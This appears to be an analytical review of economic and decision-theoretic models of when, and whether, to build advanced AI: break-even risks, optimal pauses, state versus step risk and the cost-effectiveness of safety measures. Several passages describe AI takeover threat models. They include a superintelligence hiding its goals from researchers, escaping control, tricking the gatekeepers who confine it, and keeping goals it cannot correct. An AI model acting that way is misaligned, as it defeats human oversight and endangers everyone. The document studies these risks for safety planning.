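Suppose there are only two options, building advanced AI at once and never building it. Let V₁ be the value of the future if advanced AI succeeds, V₀ the value of a future without it, and x the probability of a catastrophe worth 0. Building has the higher expected utility if (1 − x) × V₁ is greater than V₀, which means

x < 1 − V₀/V₁

In the worked example, V₀ is 50 and V₁ is 100, so the break-even risk is 50 percent. If life without advanced AI were 90 percent as good as life with it, the break-even risk would be 10 percent. Three published analyses use versions of this rule, and their break-even risks range from almost zero to 97 percent.

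### If AI lengthens lives

Bostrom measures both futures by how long people alive today can expect to live. If a person has the same chance m of dying every year, their life expectancy is 1/m years. Weighting the years by their quality q, building at once is better for people alive today if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where 0 stands for life without superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. His figures of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it correspond to death rates of 2.5 percent and about 0.07 percent a year. With equal quality of life, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. He also considers a much smaller gain of 20 years, which gives 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

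| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

He compares developing advanced AI to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation they will die, probably within months. On this view, the common comparison with Russian roulette is wrong because it assumes that a person who doesn't play is safe.

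### If AI makes people richer

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. The 2023 working-paper version starts with an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it.

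One more year of use makes people 10 percent richer, so for every later year of life they gain a tenth of a year's consumption. They also take a 1 percent chance of losing those later years. At today's American incomes a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the expected loss is 0.06. The gain is larger, and it makes sense to start. But as people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop when

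v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Here g/δ is 10, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

How long that takes depends on γ, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches ten. With γ = 2, it has to grow by only 57 percent.

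| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss from the first year (0.12) exceeds the gain (0.10), so people should never start using AI, for any of these values of γ. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", but with logarithmic utility, switching from one to the other changes the best choice from 40 years of use to none.

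A second model has the same form as the break-even rule. Society either adopts the AI and faces a single risk of extinction at that moment, or never adopts it. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
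| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, replacing fast growth with unlimited wealth adds only about 2 percentage points to the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate adds 24. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, so with deaths at 1 percent a year, the weight on later years shrinks by 2 percent a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5 percent, which increases the discounted total of future life by a third, enough on its own to justify a 25 percent risk.

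Giving the future more weight, by lowering the discount rate, can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. At γ = 2 with unlimited wealth, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they halve.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and they break it into four probabilities:

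- p₁, that somebody develops AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people
- p₂, that this AI takes over the important decisions
- p₃, that its goals are then incompatible with human flourishing
- p₄, that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change or people learn that they were mistaken

Either kind of bad goal leads to doom, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

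The second kind may take decades to cause harm. For example, an AI might keep pursuing growth after the side effects of that growth became deadly. In this model, the enormous economic gains also depend on a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is 19 percent. But a government deciding whether to build the AI wants to know the risk if it goes ahead, so it should set p₁ to 1, which raises the risk to 37.5 percent. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates from well-known people, ranging from under 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to over 95 percent for Yudkowsky. These need the same caution, because a low estimate is a reason to build AI only if its author thinks AI is safe, not if they think nobody will build it soon.

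They then ask how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate. In their main case a takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent and γ (which they call θ) is 1.5. The planner would accept:

- a risk of immediate extinction of up to 0.28 percent
- certain extinction, if it came at least 196 years after the takeover
- a risk of up to 1.2 percent that the AI can't correct its goals and causes extinction after 50 years, alongside a tiny immediate risk
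- no version in which the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption

The first two results are closely related. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything that happens more than 196 years from now has about 0.28 percent of the total weight. The planner gains so little from extra wealth that it is worth giving up only 0.28 percent of the future's discounted value, either by accepting a 0.28 percent chance of losing the whole future or by accepting certain extinction in 196 years. Anyone who thinks it monstrous to plan for human extinction in 196 years should object to the discount rate, because it gives so little weight to everything lost after that date.

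As in the growth models, the result depends heavily on γ. Lowering γ from 2 to 1 raises the tolerable risk of immediate extinction from about 0.001 percent to 45 percent.

### Why the answers differ so much

The table runs from the 97 percent result to the most cautious one. The second and third rows come from applying Bostrom's formula for discounted life-years to his own figures.

| What successful AI brings | Discount rate | Break-even risk |
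|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | None | 97% |
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 3% | 44% |
| 60 years of life instead of 40 | 3% | 15% |
| Unlimited wealth, no extra years (Jones, γ = 2) | 1% | 7% |
| 30% growth, no extra years (Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5) | 3% | 0.28% |

At a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, the government in the worked example would develop advanced AI under the assumptions in the first two rows and give it up under those in the other three. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would give it up in every row except perhaps the first, where they would develop it if they put the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent but not if they put it at 98 percent.

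Discounting more than halves the first figure. Reluctance to gamble with one's life lowers it much less. If a life 35 times as long is worth only 14 times as much, the undiscounted break-even risk is still 93 percent.

When AI brings only wealth, the figure is low because at γ = 2 even unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. That would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. The figure in the fourth row is half that because people would keep getting richer without AI.

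The drop from 7 to 0.28 percent is harder to spot. Growiec and Prettner assign zero value to a year of life at the minimum consumption needed for survival, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, they already have more than 99.5 percent of the well-being that any amount of wealth could bring, so AI can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million for each year of life.

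This seems far too high. Jones estimates that Americans live about 50 times as well as people in the least developed countries, where most people survive. Using his six years of consumption and changing nothing else in the planner's problem raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent at γ = 1.5, and from 0.001 percent to about 8 percent at γ = 2. A planner who expects only wealth from AI still has good reason to reject it at the risks many experts fear. But the claim that AI would have to be almost perfectly safe depends largely on where the model sets zero utility.

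### Killing most people to extend the lives of the rest

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. Most people would call it an atrocity to adopt a policy that was certain to kill 97 out of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each. Yet the policy counts as an improvement when measured by the average number of years people can expect to live, which would rise from 40 now to 42.

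The gamble on superintelligence is even worse in one respect, because failure would leave nobody alive, while the atrocity would leave about 240 million people to have children and rebuild. So someone who rejects the atrocity and cares at all about future generations has a reason to reject the gamble too. Choosing a lower risk doesn't remove the problem, because killing 10 percent of people to give everyone else a very long life would also be appalling.

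A defender of the calculation can reply that picking people to kill is morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same. The atrocity also divides people into the dead and the extremely long-lived, whereas everybody shares one fate in the gamble, and some egalitarians care about that difference. These are good reasons to think the atrocity is worse in some ways, but they don't show that the gamble is acceptable. Showing that would take more than a calculation of life expectancy, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

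The other two analyses have a similar problem. Jones treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He accepts that people who think extinction is worse would want lower limits. Growiec and Prettner point out that a population can recover from individual deaths by having children, so humanity may have reason to be more careful about extinction than individuals are about their own lives.

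### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that the timing paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

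That is a guess, and a survey could test it. Answers would probably depend on age and health, since a dying patient has little to lose. If developing superintelligence requires people's consent, banning it seems to require consent too. If superintelligence could have cured people, a ban makes the decision for those who would have taken the risk and who die while the ban is in force, whereas a vote would at least count their preferences.

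Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the choice, and that these people's careers suggest they have exceptionally little fear of such risks. Competition might also make them feel forced to go ahead. In either case, the break-even risk applied in practice could be much higher than the one most people would choose.

### Future generations

Haggstrom mainly objects that Bostrom's analysis covers only people alive today. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the impersonal view for later work, but Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chose to publish first, since policymakers may act on it.

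But giving up advanced AI forever could also deprive humanity of most of its future, so counting future generations doesn't settle the comparison in favour of relinquishment. In the break-even rule, V₀ is almost as large as V₁ if human scientists would eventually achieve the same things without advanced AI, so hardly any risk is worth taking. If they never would, V₀ may be a tiny fraction of V₁, and even a very high risk could be worth taking.

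### The same benefits without advanced AI

People alive today might also live longer without superintelligence. Medical research could slow ageing, as could specialised AI systems that are far from being able to take over. Bostrom agrees that this would weaken the case for launching superintelligence soon. He thinks slowing ageing this way is more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away, partly because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

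Suppose there is a probability k that people alive today will get their 1,400 years without advanced AI, and otherwise they have 40. The break-even risk becomes

0.97 × (1 − k)

A 50 percent chance of another route to long life therefore lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 49 percent. Doubts about what AI itself can do for medicine matter much less. If a successful launch had only a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, their life expectancy would still be 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77 percent. So the stronger objection to the 97 percent figure is that people could conquer ageing without advanced AI.

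A smaller medical advance would make little difference. If treatments developed without advanced AI gave people 100 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would still be 93 percent.

### The risks of going without

The usual reply to all these objections is that a world without advanced AI isn't safe either. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is equally true, because everyone alive will otherwise die of age, illness or something else. This is a strong point if only people alive now count, but it is much weaker for anyone who also cares whether there are people in 200 years, because extinction, unlike ordinary deaths, would leave no children behind.

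Humanity as a whole also faces other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and Bostrom expects them to grow as other technologies become more powerful. Growiec and Prettner think these dangers are small compared with those of AI. They expect humanity to last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faces only natural risks, and they suggest that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 or 100. If the starting figure is 300,000 years, this leaves 3,000 to 30,000 years, or an extinction risk of about 0.3 to 3 percent per century. A century without advanced AI would then be much safer than a launch with even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

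Giving up AI forever is different from delaying it, because even a small risk of extinction from other causes adds up over time. Suppose humanity would last 3,000 years on average without advanced AI, and 300,000 with an AI that protected it from everything except natural disasters. If every century counts equally, developing AI would break even with giving it up at a 99 percent risk of extinction from AI. AI might not provide this protection, and Growiec and Prettner note that it could also help someone design a deadly pathogen or push a nuclear crisis out of control. But even if it did, people who waited a century and then launched a safer system could still gain most of those 300,000 years.

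## How long a delay is worth its cost?

A government that wants advanced AI eventually still has to decide when to launch it. Each month of delay gives researchers more time to make the launch safe, but people die in that month who might otherwise have lived to benefit. Waiting another month makes sense as long as the benefit of reducing the risk outweighs the harm from the delay.

### The stopping rule

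Bostrom works this out for people alive today, at first without discounting. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate of m₀ a year. A successful launch lowers the rate to m₁, and a failed one kills everyone. Safety research reduces the probability of failure over time:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−kt)

P₀ is the risk of launching today, t is the delay in years and k is the speed of safety progress. If k is 0.1, each year of work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so a 50 percent risk falls to 45 percent after one year and 41 percent after two.

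Someone who faces a death rate of m can expect to live 1/m years, so a successful launch gives each person still alive 1/m₁ years. A little more waiting changes a person's life expectancy in three ways, expressed here per year of delay:

- The launch becomes safer, which adds kP/m₁ years.
- The person might die before the launch, which takes away m₀(1 − P)/m₁ years.
- The person lives through the delay itself, which adds 1 year.

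Waiting pays as long as the two gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by m₁ and rearranging gives

P > (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

The right-hand side is the stopping risk. The government should wait until the risk of launching falls to this level, then launch.

Bostrom's figures are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. With k = 0.1, the stopping risk is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes about nine and a half years to fall to that level. Bostrom's appendix gives the best launch date directly:

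t* = (1/k) × ln[P₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

This is the same rule solved for time, and it also gives 9.5 years.

At the start, another month of research adds 5.8 years to each person's life expectancy and takes away 1.4. After nine and a half years, the gain and loss from another month are both 2.3 years. Delaying the launch until then raises life expectancy from 700 to about 899 years, although 21 percent of the people alive at the start die before the launch. The date doesn't have to be exact, since launching after 5 or 15 years would still give about 866 years. Waiting 30 years would give 666, which is worse than launching at once.

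Bostrom notes that Binder (2021) published an earlier form of the rule. Binder wanted to maximise humanity's chance of survival, so the only drawback of waiting is the background risk of extinction from other causes. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly background risk. If a successful launch ends all danger and the background risk is m a year, the stopping risk is m/(k + m). With k = 0.1 and a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is 1 percent. A government that cared only about its own survival, and saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, would launch at 9 percent.

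### Fast and slow safety progress

The best delay depends on k in a way that is easy to get wrong. The table applies the rule to three starting risks.

| Speed of safety progress (k) | Stopping risk | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | None | None | 26 years |
| 0.05 | 32% | None | 8.7 years | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 4 months | 9.5 years | 15 years |
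| 0.2 | 11% | 3.1 years | 7.7 years | 11 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 5.9 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |

The best delay is longest when research is slow enough to take years but fast enough to justify the deaths during the wait. With faster progress, researchers soon finish most of the work, and with slower progress, each year of waiting reduces risk too little. At k = 0.02 and a starting risk of 50 percent, for example, a year of research removes one percentage point of risk while 2.5 percent of people die. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with most of the best delays under ten years. The exception is a launch that is almost certain to fail and that research can hardly make safer, which should never happen.

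So learning that safety research works less well than expected doesn't always support a longer delay. If the starting risk is 50 percent, learning that k is 0.2 instead of 0.5 adds about three years to the best delay, but learning that it is 0.02 instead of 0.05 removes the case for waiting. Nobody knows which of these values of k is closest to the truth, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*).

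### Discounting and a better life

Discounting can move the best launch date in either direction, but a better life after the launch can only move it earlier. The next table uses Bostrom's fuller formula to show by how much, with the same 50 percent starting risk and k = 0.1.

| Discount rate | Life after launch is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 years | 9.3 years | 9.2 years |
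| 3% | 11.6 years | 6.7 years | 4.0 years |
| 5% | 12.8 years | 5.7 years | 2.2 years |

Without discounting, the quality of life after the launch hardly matters, because 1,400 years of life already outweigh anything that happens during the wait. At a 3 percent discount rate, quality matters much more, but the best delay never falls below about 3.4 years, however good that life might be. People have to survive the launch to enjoy it, and before that point research is still reducing the risk faster than deaths and discounting reduce the expected benefit.

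Most people are also reluctant to risk the years they already have. Bostrom's usual allowance for this raises the 6.7-year delay in the middle of the table to about 8.5 years.

### Speed first, then a short pause

All of these calculations assume that developers could launch today and that safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom's multiphase model drops both assumptions. Phase 1 lasts until advanced AI exists, and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He expects progress to slow as the easy discoveries run out, so he divides Phase 2 into four stages. Progress is very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about a year,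 moderate again for several years, and very slow after that.

He calculates the best pause for eight scenarios, in which advanced AI becomes available after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and for starting risks from 1 to 99 percent. Across a wide range of these, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

The stopping rule explains why. Suppose the risk is 50 percent when advanced AI first exists, and take the following invented speeds of progress.

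| Stage of the pause | Length | k | Stopping risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 3 months | 2 | 1.2% | 30% |
| Fast | 1 year | 0.5 | 4.6% | 18% |
| Slow | Several years | 0.1 | 19% | Already launched |
| Very slow | No limit | 0.01 | 69% | Already launched |

The government waits through the first two stages because the risk stays above the stopping risk. When progress slows, the stopping risk jumps to 19 percent, and the actual risk is already below that. So the government launches after 15 months instead of after nine and a half years. It would also launch after 15 months if the starting risk were 20 percent, after three months if it were 5 percent, and after about five and a half years if it were 80 percent.

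The windfall also gives the government a reason to hurry through Phase 1. Bostrom summarises the strategy of hurrying and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose advanced AI would normally arrive in five years, but the government could have it today, when launching would carry a 50 percent risk. Building it now and pausing for 15 months gives people a life expectancy of about 1,109 years. Waiting the five years and then pausing for 15 months gives about 1,070. The slower plan lowers the risk at launch from 18 percent to 11, but it launches five years later, and people die in the meantime. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a five-year Phase 1, the best plan launches 1.3 years from the start, 3.7 years before advanced AI would otherwise have existed.

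A higher ordinary death rate shortens the delay worth taking, because more people die during the wait. In the steady model, doubling the rate to 5 percent a year cuts the delay from nine and a half years to about four. Bostrom thinks that if the rate changes suddenly around the arrival of advanced AI, it is more likely to rise than fall, because slightly weaker systems could help people make biological weapons or could set off a war, while new medicines need years of trials.

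A breakthrough against ageing would have the opposite effect, even before it saved anyone. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would do them less harm than a ten-year delay does at current death rates. In the multiphase model, Bostrom lets the death rate fall to 1 in 1,400 when Phase 2 begins. At a 3 percent discount rate, the best pauses get only somewhat longer, because most of the safety gains still come early. At 1.5 percent, some become much longer, especially where the risk is still high after the fast stages.

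### Will the safety windfall come?

The case for hurrying depends on safety research speeding up once the dangerous system exists. There is good reason to expect some improvement. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) notes that experiments on the wrong kind of AI may not carry over to superintelligence, and that researchers will be surer of working on the right kind as it gets closer. But this improvement is gradual, and much of it could come before the final system exists. According to Gan, Dario Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Any improvement that comes from such models reduces the benefit of rushing to the final system.

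The real system could also mislead the people who study it. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or intelligence, and he sees growing evidence that current systems are beginning to develop such awareness. He is replying to Amodei, but the point also applies to Bostrom's pause. Studying the system makes the launch safer only if its behaviour in the laboratory is a good guide to its behaviour afterwards. Using it as a research assistant has a similar problem, because researchers would rely on its help before knowing whether they could trust it.

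If there is no windfall, hurrying does no harm provided the pause can last as long as necessary. With k = 0.1 throughout and a 50 percent risk today, the best launch date is nine and a half years away whether advanced AI arrives now or in five years. But real pauses may have to be short. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leading country that stopped. The next table therefore limits the pause to one year and shows life expectancy under each plan, using the same invented speeds as before.

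| Plan | With the windfall | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI now, then pause for a year | 1,082 years | 749 years |
| Build it in five years, then pause for a year | 1,058 years | 880 years |

Hurrying gains 24 years if the windfall comes and loses 131 if it doesn't, so it is the better plan only if the windfall has a probability of at least 85 percent. Other speeds would give a different threshold, but the loss is generally larger than the gain because someone who hurries and finds that research is still slow has given up five years of safety work and has no time to make it up.

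Bostrom thinks technical difficulty and competition largely determine when advanced AI arrives, so decision makers may have more influence over the pause at the end, where a small change also does more good. This is a strong reason to prepare for a late pause but a weak reason to speed up Phase 1, because if people can't do much to change the arrival date, they can't do much to bring it forward.

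### State risk and step risk

Another drawback of a late pause is that the dangerous system already exists while people wait. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, comes from being in a vulnerable situation and grows with the time spent in it. Step risk comes with a particular advance, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and doesn't depend on how long people wait beforehand unless they use the time to make the step safer.

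Gan's model of an AI laboratory includes both. A system that is already running might escape control at any time, which is a state risk. Training a stronger one, whose properties nobody knows yet, is a step risk. Leaving safety research aside, the total over a series of capability levels is

H = Σ (hᵢ × Tᵢ + sᵢ)

where hᵢ is the hazard per year at level i (the chance that catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't yet), Tᵢ is the number of years spent there and sᵢ is the risk of the step to that level. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down raises every Tᵢ and leaves every sᵢ alone, so slowness by itself makes things worse. A delay helps only if people use it to lower hᵢ or sᵢ.

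The state risk a pause adds depends on when it happens. Gan's main scenario starts from the same figures as the model of racing labs, 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers that chance to 40 percent. The pause itself adds only 0.018 to H, because the first system is fairly weak, while the knowledge gained cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Gan set the speed of safety research to produce the 40 percent, which comes from the AI Futures Project, so the result isn't independent evidence that pauses work. A late pause in the same scenario could add much more risk, because the state hazard is about 0.6 a month just before the end. A pause at that point would carry a chance of catastrophe of over 40 percent in its first month.

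Bostrom's late pause would be much safer than Gan's case if developers could keep the new system confined. Gan's state hazard applies to a system in use, while Bostrom's pause comes before wide deployment. However, researchers only get the windfall if they run the system and get it to do useful work. The more freedom they give it to speed up their research, the closer the pause comes to Gan's case.

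Gan does not conclude that early pauses are generally better. Early research protects people during all the steps that follow, but later research may be more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date.

### When going faster is safer

If most of the danger is state risk, speed can reduce it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this to technology as a whole. In its simplest model, civilisation passes through every level of technology in turn, and each level has its own hazard. The total risk is the sum, over all levels, of the hazard multiplied by the time spent at that level. Moving faster shortens the time at each level and so lowers the total, even though the hazard may rise for a while as people reach dangerous technologies sooner.

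Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such disasters kept returning the world to 1924, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

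The argument needs a reason to think the hazard will eventually fall towards zero, since otherwise catastrophe is certain at most speeds. The proposed reason is that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they give up more consumption to protect it. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The hazard falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of lasting only if γ, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1.

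In their example, γ is 1.5 and the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, rising for about another 25 years before it declines. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is 65 percent, and a sudden jump that put all technology ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a small gain for such a large change, but it would be worth a great deal to anyone who gives weight to future generations.

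The result depends on several conditions. The first, and the most important for AI, is that everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology can accelerate but safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. A large enough acceleration then reduces a positive chance of survival to zero. Advanced AI that arrives five years early is much closer to this counterexample than to a ten-year jump in all technology, because laws, treaties and much safety research would still take as long as before.

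Step risk also weakens the argument. Going faster doesn't change the total step risk if each advance carries the same risk at any speed, but it increases the total if advances are more dangerous when several happen at once. The table shows both cases for ten levels of technology, using invented numbers. The state hazard is 0.01 a year. The step risk per level is 0.02 in the first case and 0.04 multiplied by the number of levels passed each year in the second.

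| Time to pass ten levels | Catastrophe, same step risk at any speed | Catastrophe, steps riskier when rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 26% | 39% |
| 20 years | 33% | 33% |
| 40 years | 45% | 39% |

In the second case the safest speed is in the middle. In a passage of *Existential Risk and Growth* quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly conclude that when rushing makes experiments riskier, the safest growth rate may be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The abstract of the paper's December 2025 version adds that this rate "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). For AI, whether it is high depends on how much of the danger comes from rushing, which is an input to their model.

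A third problem is that the Kuznets curve depends on somebody choosing safety policy well. According to a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman criticised Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper for treating policy as if all of humanity were making one decision about how much consumption to exchange for safety. Growiec and Prettner likewise note that a lack of coordination could stop the hazard from falling. Competing companies and countries spend less on safety than they would if they decided together, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can reverse their result. The planner they require may care little about the distant future and need only weigh risk sensibly for its own purposes, but a race between AI developers has no planner.

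A reader discussing *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that people may be at the foot of a "risk mountain", with little danger now and a very high peak ahead. A high peak alone doesn't defeat the argument for faster growth, because in the simplest model people have to go through the dangerous period anyway, and going through it quickly is safer. The objection works if people can use the time before that period to reduce the peak risk. The same reader suggests doing this by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

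### Counting future generations

On an impersonal view, ordinary deaths during a delay matter far less than extinction. The stopping rule still applies, but the harm from waiting becomes the risk of extinction from other causes, as in Binder's version.

McAleese estimates that a year of delay would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point and add only about 0.003 percentage points of state risk from things like asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. If those were the only other dangers, he thinks humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. But other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, also carry step risks, and a safe superintelligence could help people survive them. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts these other step risks at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI.

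An 8 percent risk spread evenly over the century is a hazard of about 0.08 percent a year. With k = 0.1, the stopping risk is 0.8 percent, and a starting risk of 50 percent justifies a delay of about 41 years. With state risk alone, the delay would be about 74 years. Both delays are finite because each year of research removes less risk than the one before, while the other dangers continue. McAleese would also slow the other dangerous technologies, which would make a longer wait for AI safer. If people can't slow them and they turn out to be more dangerous than AI, building AI sooner would be better by the same reasoning.

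Many people care about both their own lives and the future of humanity, and they can compromise between the two. In the original example, a launch after nine and a half years gives people alive today the longest life expectancy, 899 years, with a 19 percent risk of extinction. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 7 percent.

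## How does safety research compare with other measures?

A delay makes a launch safer only if researchers use the time well, and a government can also fund safety research without a delay. To compare research with relinquishment or tighter controls on AI systems, an analyst has to estimate how much each would lower the probability of catastrophe and what it would cost. Barrett and Baum's pathways model shows where those estimates belong but doesn't include the numbers.

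### From actions to probabilities

The model combines two kinds of diagram. One is the fault tree, in which gates connect each event to the conditions below it. An event above an AND gate requires all the conditions below it, while an event above an OR gate requires only one. If the conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate, so two conditions with a 30 percent chance each give 9 percent. At an OR gate, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 minus the probability that none does, so the same two conditions give 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. Engineers have long used fault trees for nuclear power plants.

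An influence diagram adds arrows from the things people can decide to the events those decisions make more or less likely. Barrett and Baum draw arrows from five interventions:

| Intervention | Condition it acts on | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Whether anyone builds a self-improving AI, and whether they contain it | Can overlook secret projects |
| Encouraging safety research | Whether people succeed in giving the AI safe goals | Somebody has to know which research lowers the risk |
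| Enhancing human abilities | Whether people can keep up with the AI as it improves | The technology may arrive too late |
| Confinement | Whether the AI can affect the outside world | The AI may trick its gatekeepers |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Whether the AI can gain an overwhelming advantage | The enforcers need the ability and the motive |

Each arrow leads to one type of failure, because an intervention may work against some failures and not others. For example, enhanced people could perhaps keep up with an AI that improved over several years, but not with one that improved overnight. Safety research has 30 arrows. Barrett and Baum consider three approaches to safe goals: proving mathematically before launch that the goals are safe, training the AI as it grows, and any other approach. Each can fail in five ways (nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an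 adversary interferes, or something else happens), and each failure can come before or during the AI's rapid improvement. To estimate how safety research affects the risk, an analyst would in principle need a separate estimate for each arrow.

### Research against relinquishment

A smaller tree is easier to calculate with. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that it gains a decisive advantage over humanity, a 50 percent chance that its goals are unsafe, and a 60 percent chance that nothing deters it from acting on them. These numbers are invented and separate from the running example. The risk of catastrophe is

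0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

Suppose safety research costs 10 units and halves the chance of unsafe goals, while relinquishment costs 500 units and cuts the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence from 80 to 20 percent.

| Measure | Risk | Points removed | Cost | Points removed per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 12% | 0 | 0 | |
| Safety research | 6% | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Relinquishment | 3% | 9 | 500 | 1.8 |
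| Both | 1.5% | 10.5 | 510 | 2.1 |

Per unit of cost, research removes 33 times as much risk as relinquishment. This is a cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal. Barrett and Baum recommend this method because it lets an analyst compare measures without first deciding what preventing extinction is worth. They illustrate it with the same two options. Relinquishment might greatly reduce the risk, but governments would have to pay to enforce it and everyone would lose the benefits of superintelligence and of related, narrower AI. Research might also reduce the risk, at a much smaller cost. They give no figures and conclude only that research could be more cost-effective, "depending on the details".

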